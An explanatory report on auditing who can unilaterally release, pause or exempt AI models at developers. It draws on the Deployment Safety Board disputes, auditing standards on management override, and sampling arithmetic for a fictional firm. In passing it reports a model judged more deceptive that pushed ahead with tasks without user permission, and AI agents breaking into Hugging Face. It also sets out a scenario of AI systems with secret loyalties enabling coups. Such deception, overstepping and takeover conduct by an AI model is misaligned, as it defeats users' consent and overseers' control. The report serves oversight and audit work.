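# Auditing who can act alone on safety-relevant decisions at AI developers

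## What it means for one person to be able to decide

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, decide most safety questions about those systems themselves, including when a new model is fit for release, which tests it has to pass first, and what to do when it fails one. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Under these frameworks, experts usually advise on each important decision, executives approve it, and a committee of the board provides oversight. But one executive may still be able to release a model, waive a test or switch off a safeguard without anyone else's agreement, and auditors cannot tell from the framework alone whether such a person exists.

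In this report, a safety-relevant decision is a choice that changes the risk from an AI system. A person has unilateral authority over such a decision if they can make it take effect without anyone else's independent agreement. A second signature from a subordinate who would never refuse does not count as independent agreement.

### The decisions

Release is the decision that outsiders see. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

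Developers use most models internally before anyone outside the company can use them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, call this internal deployment and define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They also note that under laws in California and New York, developers should review their safeguards when they decide to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". Some staff work with versions that lack the public product's safety filters, so somebody has to decide who gets access to those versions.

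Someone must also decide when to pause and restart training. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company had already halted many research jobs after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. It assessed each job before letting it resume. One halt can therefore lead to many restarts, each of which needs somebody's approval and few of which will attract much attention.

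Some safety-relevant decisions look like paperwork. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company assigns models to risk tiers for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Test results inform the assignment, but it also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Whoever makes that judgment largely determines which safeguards the model needs. The framework also calls for judgments on whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable and whether the law requires the company to report an incident.

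Decisions about redaction also belong on the list. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models with some passages removed. It must obtain a full outside review if the report covers a model above a certain capability threshold and the redactions leave out information that an outside researcher would consider important. Both conditions are matters of judgment, so the people who make those judgments also determine whether the review is required.

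Finally, a company can change the framework itself, and a person who could do this alone would not need to break the rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. At OpenAI, the legal department runs the process for the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and material updates go to a board committee "for oversight", a weaker term than approval.

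### Formal authority, effective permission and deference

Unilateral authority can come from three places, and an auditor has to look for each of them differently.

Formal authority is the power that charters, policies and delegations give a person in writing, so an auditor can identify it by reading those documents. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". If a delegation named the chief executive alone to act for the leadership, the chief executive would have formal authority to overrule the group.

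Effective permission is what a person's accounts and roles allow in the company's software, regardless of company policy. For example, an engineer on night duty might have an account that can change the filters on a live model. Even if the policy reserves such changes for a committee, the software accepts her command. After the July break-in, OpenAI reduced standing privileges, Help Net Security reports. These are powers that an account holds all the time, rather than powers granted for one task and then withdrawn.

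Deference is colleagues' habit of going along with a person who has no formal right to decide alone. Suppose a founder with no role in the release process and no account on the release system remarks that the new model should ship on Thursday. The two people whose signatures the policy requires both sign on Wednesday, and the records show nothing wrong.

A person can have technical permission, a formal right to decide, or the deference of colleagues without having the other two. An engineer may have the permission but no right, and no colleagues who would follow her lead. A founder may have only his colleagues' deference. A board chair may have a written right to halt a training run, but no account that can halt it and a staff who would call the chief executive before obeying. An audit that checked only formal authority would identify the chair, who is the least able of the three to put a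 decision into effect.

### Approving, overriding, blocking and stopping

"Power to decide" also covers several different acts. Approving means giving the agreement that lets something go ahead. Overriding means bypassing a control or setting aside the result it would have produced. A control is any step meant to prevent or detect a wrong decision, such as a required review. For example, an executive approves a release by signing it after the model passes its tests, but overrides a control by shipping the model after it fails or by marking the failed test "not applicable". Blocking keeps something from starting, while stopping ends something already under way.

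Many people who oppose letting one person approve a dangerous run are content to let one person block or stop it. OpenAI's proposals lean this way. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that a frontier reinforcement learning run should not continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, meaning an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run.

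Suppose three leaders must all approve a run before it goes ahead, and each has a one-in-ten chance of missing a problem that should stop it. If they judge independently, all three will miss the problem once in a thousand times. If two of them simply follow the third, the chance that the bad run goes ahead rises to one in ten, even though all three approved it. Requiring unanimous approval also blocks more sound runs. If each leader independently has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly vetoing a sound run, at least one of them will veto it about 27% of the time.

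The argument for accepting that drawback is that a mistaken veto or halt wastes time and expensive computing, while a mistaken start may do irreversible harm. OpenAI has built some of this asymmetry into a software system called Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job that runs AI agents must be linked to an approved safety case. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised. If a monitoring system sends a request to terminate a job, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself goes down, all requests for model output fail. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under the September guidelines, a run should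 pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

The power to resume a run belongs in the same category as the power to start one, because anyone who can restart a run alone can override everyone else's power to stop it. An auditor who finds a well-built stop button therefore still has to ask who can restart the run after it is used.

Stopping can also cause harm, and it may not halt everything already under way. *AI's kill switch*, an opinion piece in Gulf News, gives the example of an AI agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Halting the agent may not cancel the payment. A person with unlimited power to order a stop could also use it to end a safety test that was going to produce awkward results. Each use of the power therefore needs a record and a later review, even if no one else has to approve it first.

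### Should one person decide?

There are reasonable arguments for concentrating authority. Committees are slow, and Stix and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's expectation that people will have to make decisions in periods "relatively short on human timescales" once AI systems do much of the research. Committees also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, since each member can blame the others for a bad outcome. OpenAI's September guidelines hold the senior managers in charge of a training run accountable, including in their performance reviews, for its safety case and the response to any incident. Limiting access to a powerful model to a few people can also reduce the risk of misuse, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge, though they add that it may limit accountability and oversight of what those people do with it.

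But a lone decision-maker's errors go unchecked. So does the influence of their interests, such as an executive's interest in meeting a launch date or beating a competitor. They also don't have to give reasons, because they don't have to persuade anyone.

The need for speed seems to be a strong reason to let one person order a stop but a weak reason to let one person approve a release, because a company that has spent weeks testing a model can wait an afternoon for a second signature. Accountability does not require sole power either, since one named person can answer for a decision that needed two people's agreement.

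Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or a single person, seize control of a state. In the past, people seizing power needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that replaced them might be loyal to one leader, might have secret loyalties trained into them by their builders, or might give a few insiders exclusive use of superhuman abilities in strategy and hacking. Forethought considers insiders the most significant security threat, above all senior executives who "might have or demand permissions". An executive who demands a permission and gets it has turned other people's deference into effective permission. Forethought's proposed remedies include requiring several parties to approve access to models without guardrails, and separation of duties, here meaning that different teams control different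 stages of development. The paper concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that other powerful people would resist and that an opportunist may never try if no easy opening appears.

Stix and colleagues raise a similar worry about internal deployment. In one of their scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model and begin to use it for their own ends, perhaps drifting into it gradually without a plan. Unlike ordinary corporate abuse, this might not require intermediaries or leave a paper trail, so auditors could lack the testimony and documents they rely on. They propose a dedicated team and an oversight board to supervise internal use.

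Both reports, published in early 2025, rely on scenarios and assume AI systems far more capable than those of the time. A reader who doubts the coup scenarios could still want the audit to guard against an honest executive acting in a hurry. At least one developer takes the larger worry seriously. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry restrict the ability of insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get round the rules on internal use. It adds that it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

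### Audits, examinations and evaluations

An audit is a systematic check of a company's records or conduct against stated criteria, by someone who did not do the work. External auditors come from an independent firm, though the company usually hires and pays them. Internal auditors work in a department of the company. They know the business far better than outsiders do, but their careers depend on the company, so well-run firms have them report to the board as well as to the managers they check. Banks have long undergone both kinds of audit, as well as supervisory examinations, which are inspections by a public authority with legal power to demand documents and answers.

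Model evaluation, by contrast, tests the AI system itself, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon or whether it deceives its users. Even a flawless evaluation doesn't show who could have released the model despite a failing result. Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction. It provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures, and treats outside review of whether its risk assessments are sound separately.

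Auditors of procedure check both the design of every control, meaning whether it would work if people followed it, and its operation, meaning whether people did follow it. Take a rule that two people must approve each release. If the software lets one person approve twice from two accounts, the design is bad. If the software is sound but an executive had an administrator switch the check off, the design was good but the operation failed. OpenAI lists SOC 2 Type II audits among its security checks. SOC 2 is an accountants' standard for reporting on controls over data and systems. A Type I report covers design at a single date, while a Type II report also covers operation over a period of months.

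This report tests the methods in later sections on a fictional developer, Larkfield. Larkfield's rules require two people, neither of whom reports to the other, to approve every safety-relevant decision. In one year its staff log 200 such decisions: releases, internal deployments, waived tests, changes to safeguards, halts and restarts. The company follows its rules for 197 of them, but the other three take effect with the approval of only one executive. An auditor who draws a modest random sample from the log will probably pick none of the three. The log also contains only the decisions that somebody chose to enter.

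## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board: a release without review and a disputed exemption

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and built products on its models, set up a joint process for reviewing new models before release. The Deployment Safety Board was in charge of it. An unusual amount has since become public about how people bypassed the board or tried to, partly because Elon Musk sued OpenAI.

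Microsoft (2023) described the process in a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". That wording covers Microsoft products built on OpenAI models as well as OpenAI's own launches. For each review, staff wrote up how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and any outside evaluations. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately. Microsoft's description of the board does not include the thresholds or explain who could excuse a model from review.

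OpenAI also has a board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive, and press reports sometimes call both bodies "the board". Here "the safety board" means the joint review body and "the directors" means the board of directors.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft gave some users of its Bing search engine in India access to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The safety board had not approved the test.

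Accounts differ on OpenAI's part in this. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. In *OpenAI #12*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, thezvi writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, allowed it. If Altman allowed it, one OpenAI executive waived a review that belonged to a joint body. If Microsoft ignored OpenAI's advice, it didn't need anyone at OpenAI to agree, because it already had the model and a search engine to run it on. In that case, an auditor checking OpenAI's accounts and roles would never have found that Microsoft could run the test on its own.

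The directors found out about the test by accident. Windows Central reports that an employee told one of them after a directors' meeting, which Altman had attended without mentioning the test. The directors did not know there was anything to ask about, and nobody seems to have claimed that the safety board had cleared the test, so they had no such claim to check.

Microsoft's first public statements did not disclose that it had used GPT-4 in India. In February 2023, after its new Bing chatbot had alarmed journalists, a spokesperson said that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. That may be accurate about 2020, but a reader would not have guessed that GPT-4 came later. Madhyamam also reports that a Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first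 denied that the company had used GPT-4 in India, and that Microsoft later confirmed it.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until the company disbanded it in 2024, told the court in May 2026 that the model used in the test did not present a huge risk. Her concern, as reported in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, was that the company needed "strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". thezvi thinks the release could plausibly have had permanent effects on later models, because the chatbot's output ended up in later training data. That is speculative, and Campbell's argument doesn't depend on it, because a company that skips reviews of low-risk releases has no record of following the rule to fall back on when a riskier one comes.

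Press accounts often confuse the India test with a claim Altman made to the directors about approvals. According to thezvi's summary, he told them that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Helen Toner, one of the directors, found that it had approved only one. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, said in a video deposition for the trial that Altman had claimed the safety board had reviewed three variants of ChatGPT when it had reviewed one. Toner could check Altman's claim, whereas in India Microsoft had gone ahead without any approval and nobody had told the directors.

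### The disputed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

In November 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. The safety board had already reviewed GPT-4, so it was reasonable to ask whether Turbo needed a new review. Even thezvi, who thinks the directors were right to fire Altman, writes that leaving the safety board out "was not crazy". The dispute is over who decided that OpenAI could release Turbo without the board's review.

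Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. Her sworn video deposition was played in federal court in Oakland, California, on 6 May 2026. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports her testimony that Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No". She had gone to Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, and found that his statements and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she then made sure the model went through the safety board.

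Peters does not name the model, but it is very probably GPT-4 Turbo, because thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting includes the same story about that model, with the head lawyer denying that he had said what Altman attributed to him. The two accounts differ on the outcome, as thezvi writes as if the model had skipped the review. Murati's version seems more reliable because she was there and spoke under oath. If she is right, only the India test went ahead without review, though GPT-4 Turbo nearly did.

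The story reached the directors through Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, who collected dozens of examples of what he considered lies by Altman. Much of his evidence was screenshots from Murati's Slack account. The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back within days. Hagey's reporting followed in 2025 and the deposition in 2026. These three sources all seem to lead back to Murati and her messages, so they are weaker evidence than three independent witnesses would be.

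Murati later founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her a possible motive to think badly of OpenAI's chief executive. But according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she told the court that in 2023 she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, which makes a simple grudge unlikely.

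Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman told her the lawyers had cleared the model, and that Kwon's account was different when she asked him. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because the lawyer questioning her asked for her understanding, and Altman might have misheard Kwon or made too much of a passing remark. She also testified that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others, which makes an innocent explanation less likely but still possible. An auditor can leave open whether Altman lied or misunderstood, because in either case the exemption he relied on did not exist, and it would have taken effect if Murati had believed him.

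Altman's citing the lawyers also suggests that he had no formal authority to excuse a model from review, since he could otherwise have used it. On Murati's account, he relied on the lawyers' authority instead, which could work only because a colleague was likely to take the chief executive's word.

McCauley testified that the directors also depended on managers, whose information was all they had for overseeing the company. By late 2023, they had little confidence in that information. She also drew a lesson for government, calling it "very suboptimal" if "it all comes down to one CEO making those decisions" while the public good is at stake.

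### Altman's answers, the WilmerHale review and the verdict

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, had sued in 2024. He accused OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, Altman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. But not all the witnesses on safety were Musk's allies. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than xAI's.

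Altman took the stand on 12 May. Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). CNN's Gold and Delouya report in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when one of the lawyers asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy and cited the directors' accusations, he mostly asked to be directed to specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations. Those are reasonable replies to a hostile lawyer, but they don't address Murati's account of the legal clearance. A representative of OpenAI has elsewhere dismissed the GPT-4 Turbo matter as no big deal. That is a fair comment on the harm done if the model went through review after all.

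Altman and his critics agreed that no one person should be in charge of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all subjects. He also told the court that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they believed this.

OpenAI can also point to an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the firm and oversaw its inquiry into his firing (OpenAI, 2023). WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the former directors had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that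 their decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security".

TechCrunch, by contrast, lists the India test among the red flags that led to the firing. I see no real contradiction, because directors who learn from an employee that a model was released without review can lose trust in the chief executive even if they think the model was harmless.

The finding also leaves the auditor's question open. WilmerHale examined why the directors fired Altman and whether they had to. OpenAI's summary of the review contains nothing about the safety board, the India test or what Kwon said to Murati.

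The verdict does not settle the question either, so no court has accepted or rejected Murati's sworn account. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. That finding did not require anyone to decide which witnesses told the truth about a safety review. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. She had also told the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

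### What an auditor would have found in the files

The Deployment Safety Board had reviewed GPT-4, according to Microsoft's paper for the UK summit. An auditor who examined the board's files at OpenAI at the end of 2023 and picked GPT-4 as a sample would have found the risk write-up and the test results, and would have had no reason to doubt that the process worked.

To catch the India test, the auditor would have had to compare the date the safety board approved the model with the date someone outside the two companies first used it. The safety board's files would hold only the approval date. The date of first use would be in the records of the servers that ran the model, which for Bing belonged to Microsoft. An auditor hired by OpenAI would therefore have needed a right to inspect a partner's records. If the auditor had instead written to Microsoft to ask whether it had used GPT-4 in India,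 Microsoft might have repeated the denial its spokesman first gave the press.

The three enhancements would have been much easier to audit. Altman had made a specific claim about what the safety board had approved, and an auditor could have checked it against the board's records in an afternoon.

The GPT-4 Turbo release would have been hard to audit if Murati had believed Altman's claim that the legal department had cleared it. An auditor who noticed that the safety board had no file on the model would have asked why. Altman would have given legal's clearance as the reason, and Murati would have honestly repeated what he had told her. Somebody might have entered "exempt, per legal" in a release log. The auditor would then have had two senior witnesses and a document in agreement, all relying on Altman's statement alone. Auditors call such a statement a management representation, and it is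 weak evidence when the manager who makes it is the person under examination.

Kwon was the one person who could settle the question, and Murati asked him directly. Financial auditors similarly write to a company's bank to confirm its balance instead of accepting the finance director's figure. To apply this test to safety reviews, an auditor starts with a list of every model version that reached users, drawn from the systems that served those versions. The auditor sets aside the versions that the safety board approved beforehand and asks who excused each of the others. The auditor then asks that person directly, rather than through the executive who wanted the exemption, what they decided, when, and what they knew about the model at the time. An open question works better than "did you approve this?", which makes it easy for a busy lawyer to say yes.

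Confirmation from Kwon would not have been quite enough, either. A company's lawyers can advise on whether a law or a contract requires a review. But whether the safety board's own thresholds required one is a technical question about the model, and it isn't obvious that the legal department had the authority to decide it. The auditor would need to find the rule that gave the lawyers that authority, or ask the board's members whether they had agreed to the exemption.

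The test can fail if a general counsel who depends on the chief executive for his job backs him up, which is more likely if the auditor asks a year later and the model has caused no trouble. It can also fail if the company refuses to let its lawyers answer, on the ground that legal advice is confidential. The auditor can partly address these problems by asking soon after each release and treating any exemption that nobody will confirm as if it had not been granted.

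An auditor who only confirmed exemptions would also have missed the attempt to skip review that Murati describes. Because she sent GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board, the auditor would have found a file on the model and no exemption to confirm. Traces of the attempt survived in her messages and in the evidence that Sutskever gave the directors, where an auditor of the safety board's files would not have looked. To find them, the auditor would have had to ask the directors for that evidence, or privately interview the staff who prepare models for release and ask whether anyone had ever told them that a review wasn't needed.

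## The auditing standard on management override: sampling and management's word

Auditors of company accounts have long faced a version of the problem at OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board. The files look in order, and the people who could have bypassed a control also answer the auditor's questions. Auditors in more than 130 jurisdictions use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), according to its fact sheet *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*. These standards include ISA 240, on fraud, and ISA 580, on managers' written statements. Auditors of US-listed companies follow separate standards from a US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

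### Why auditors presume that managers can override controls

Suppose a company requires two clerks to approve every payment. The rule will probably stop a dishonest clerk, but it may not stop the finance director, who hired both clerks, can tell them to sign, and can alter the books afterwards. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), a national edition of the IAASB's text, gives this as the reason auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by other employees.

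Under ISA 240, auditors must treat management override of controls as a fraud risk in every audit, whatever they think of the managers. They must also presume a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue, but they can set that presumption aside in simple cases, such as a landlord with one property and one tenant. They can't do this for override, because the risk "is nevertheless present in all entities" and managers can override controls unpredictably. *Addressing the risk of management override in an ISA (UK) audit* (2018), a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), adds that totally effective controls against override are virtually impossible.

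Under the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud, auditors should assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. Because auditors presume that there is a risk of management override, they do not have to decide whether a particular chief executive would break the rules, a judgment they would otherwise base largely on their personal impression of the chief executive.

An auditor of an AI developer could start the same way, by assuming that someone senior can put a safety-relevant decision into effect alone and then looking for how they could do it. This means spending time on companies where nobody has done anything wrong, but an auditor who waited for a warning sign would depend on managers to leave one.

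### Journal entries, estimates and unusual transactions

Presuming the risk would achieve little if auditors did nothing about it, so ISA 240 prescribes three kinds of test.

Auditors must test journal entries, the lines in a company's books that move amounts between accounts. Most are routine, but a manager can make one by hand on the last day of the year that turns a loss into a profit. Auditors ask the staff who process entries whether they have noticed anything improper. They check that they have the full list of entries, test those from the end of the period, and decide whether to test the rest of the year too. According to AS 2401, suspicious entries often involve seldom-used accounts, come from people who don't normally make entries, arrive late with little explanation, or contain round numbers. A comparable entry in an AI developer's log would be a test waiver granted the night before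 a launch, with no reason given, by someone who doesn't normally grant waivers.

Auditors must also look for bias in estimates, which are figures in the accounts that rest on judgment, such as how many customers will fail to pay. They compare last year's estimates with what happened next. ICAEW points out that estimates that are each reasonable can still suggest bias when taken together.

This test would work well for AI, because assigning a model to a risk tier is the same kind of judgment. An auditor could take every model that a developer placed below a danger threshold last year and compare each placement with what outside testers, users and later incidents revealed. If every mistake let a launch go ahead, the auditor would want to know who made those judgments. The pattern wouldn't prove that one person controlled them, since a whole committee can lean towards launching.

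Finally, auditors examine significant transactions outside the normal course of business and ask what they were for. Warning signs include needless complexity and managers who haven't discussed the deal with the board. AS 2401 also requires auditors to determine whether the company authorised and approved each such transaction under its own policies. ISA 240 lists missing approval only as a warning sign, and only for deals with related parties, such as a company that a director owns. The US standard is the better model for an audit of authority. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India would have counted as unusual because it gave the public access to an unreleased model through a partner's product. An auditor who asked for the approval would have found none.

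### The 2025 revision and the US standard

ICAEW's 2018 guide shows that the presumption and all three tests predate the current text. According to its *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), the IAASB revised ISA 240 after corporate failures led people to question what auditors do about fraud, and all 16 of its members voted for the new version in March 2025. Auditors were therefore already presuming override during at least some of the period when those failures occurred. This is only weak evidence against the approach, because frauds that auditors catch early rarely become scandals.

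The revised standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. For companies that report by calendar year, the first audits under it will cover 2027, so nobody yet knows whether it helps auditors find more fraud.

Its most useful addition here is the explicit duty to obtain evidence that the list of journal entries is complete. Auditors must also design their fraud tests without favouring evidence that supports the managers' account or leaving out evidence that might contradict it. Before finishing, they must reassess whether their view of the fraud risks still holds and whether they have enough evidence. The IAASB's fact sheet also lists a new requirement to understand the company's whistleblower programme. OpenAI's directors learned of the India test from an employee, so an auditor of an AI developer would have good reason to examine how staff can report a bypassed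 review and what happens when they do.

AS 2401 has the same three tests, but its steps for testing journal entries do not include a separate check that the list of entries is complete. It is more explicit that several employees may collude to give an auditor the same misleading explanation, or false evidence that a control has been working. It lists forged electronic approvals as one way to conceal fraud, and states that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained to do so. The PCAOB has had a research project, *Consideration of Fraud in Financial Statement Audit*, on whether to revise the standard.

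### A random sample of Larkfield's log

Auditors usually test a sample of records because reading all of them would cost too much. Larkfield, the fictional developer, logged 200 decisions in the year, and in three of them one executive overrode the two-person rule. In this example, an auditor who reads the record of an override will recognise it.

The auditor draws 25 decisions at random and leaves 175 unread. The chance that the first override is among the unread decisions is 175/200. If it is, the chance that the second is there too is 174/199, and for the third it is 173/198. The chance of missing all three is therefore

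(175 × 174 × 173) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 0.67.

Two times in three, the auditor would find nothing wrong. Larger samples do better, but slowly.

| Decisions read | Chance of missing all three overrides |
|---|---|
| 22 | 70% |
| 25 | 67% |
| 59 | 35% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 126 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 0% |

The auditor has to read 126 decisions, nearly two-thirds of the log, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one override. If the executive had overridden the rule only once, the auditor would need to read 190.

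In practice, samples are much smaller than that. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed sampling experts at six large audit firms, including the Big Four. From the experts' answers, they calculated that samples for testing controls would range from 22 to 59 items. One firm also set a minimum of 25 for certain tests of revenue. The US housing department's guide for auditors, HUD (2011), gives sample sizes of 23 or 48, depending on how many failures the auditor will tolerate.

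The figure of 59 depends on the tolerable rate, the highest failure rate at which auditors would still rely on a control. If the tolerable rate is 5% and people had broken the rule in 5% of a very large number of decisions, each decision drawn at random would have a 95% chance of being clean. The chance that all 59 were clean would be 0.95 to the 59th power, or about 4.8%. A sample of 58 would give 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest sample that brings the chance below 5%. An auditor who finds no failures in 59 items can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. The PCAOB uses nearly the same example, with 60 items, in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*.

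Finding no overrides in a sample of 59 decisions does not show that nobody overrode the control. In Larkfield's log of 200 decisions, three (1.5%) took effect on one executive's word. An auditor whose sample missed all three would be right to conclude that the failure rate was below 5%, but a rate below 5% could still mean as many as nine overrides.

Tolerating some control failures makes sense when auditing accounts. As the PCAOB notes, a payment with no sign of approval may still have been proper, so a control can fail more often than the accounts are wrong. A few small errors may also make no real difference to the total. But releasing one dangerous model could matter more than Larkfield's other 199 decisions combined, and it is hard to see what rate of unapproved releases an auditor should tolerate.

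Bigger samples don't fully solve this for a developer with a long log. According to McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the American accountants' guide to sampling, the failure rate in a large population could still be 0.6% even if a sample of 500 items contains no failures. If a developer logged 10,000 changes to its safeguards in a year, 60 of them could be overrides.

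### Choosing what to read

Larkfield's auditor can easily avoid sampling by reading all 200 records. Under AS 2315, auditors should individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of leaving it to a sample. The standard also warns that sampling generally doesn't suit controls that depend on separation of duties or leave no documents. An auditor could read every record with two signatures at Larkfield and still not notice that nobody contradicts a founder.

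When a log is too long to read in full, auditors can select the riskiest items. At Larkfield, these might be every release that followed a failed test, every restart after a halt, every waiver in the week before a launch, and every decision in which one approver reports to the other. Suppose 40 of the 200 decisions meet at least one of these conditions, including all three overrides. The auditor would find all three by reading those 40 records, while a random sample of 40 would miss all three about half the time.

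Hand-picking decisions works only if the auditor guesses correctly where to look. If the overrides happened on quiet days in March, a search of launch weeks will miss them. The auditor also can't generalise from 40 hand-picked decisions to the other 160, because the 40 were chosen because they were unusual. It therefore makes sense to read all the high-risk items and a random sample of the rest.

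Managers may also learn what the auditor looks for. An executive who knows that the auditor reads every waiver from launch week can waive the test two weeks earlier. ISA 240 therefore requires auditors to make some of their choices unpredictable, for example by changing how they select items or arriving unannounced. ICAEW notes that this is difficult because auditors are expected to discuss their plans with the people in charge of the company, who are often the ones in a position to commit the fraud, so auditors have to avoid giving them too much detail.

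### Decisions that never entered the log

Suppose Larkfield's executive also put a fourth model into internal use without telling anyone to log it. The auditor could not find it even by reading all 200 records.

Auditors call this a problem of completeness. AS 2315 explains it with debts a company has left out of its books. An auditor cannot find them by sampling the recorded debts, so the auditor has to sample something the missing debts would also have affected, such as the company's payments in the following months. If the company paid a supplier in January for goods it received in December, the debt should have been in December's books. Auditors can also use shipping documents to find sales the company never recorded.

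The same approach works for AI decisions that leave a trace in a computer system. The auditor starts with the outcome and works back to the approval. For releases and internal deployments, the auditor lists every model version that answered requests during the year and looks for the approval of each one. For changes to safeguards, the auditor compares the filter settings the live model used on various dates with the settings Larkfield approved. Records of computing use would show a training job that stopped and restarted, which should match a logged halt and a logged restart. A waived test leaves no such trace, so the auditor lists the tests the rules required for each model and looks for missing results.

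If the executive's staff compile the list of model versions, they can leave out the fourth model again. ISA 240 suggests that auditors extract data directly from the company's systems when they are worried about manipulation, and consider whether anyone could have altered the data along the way. It also warns that when software transfers information automatically, a manager's interference may leave little or no visible evidence. The auditor should take the list from a system that the executive cannot edit, or compare two systems that different teams run.

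Some decisions have no outcome to trace. If an executive hears of a dangerous result and decides not to halt a run, the run continues just as it would have if nobody had noticed. To find such a decision, the auditor needs to find the warning that preceded it, perhaps in an alert system or by asking the employee who raised it.

### Authority that nobody has used

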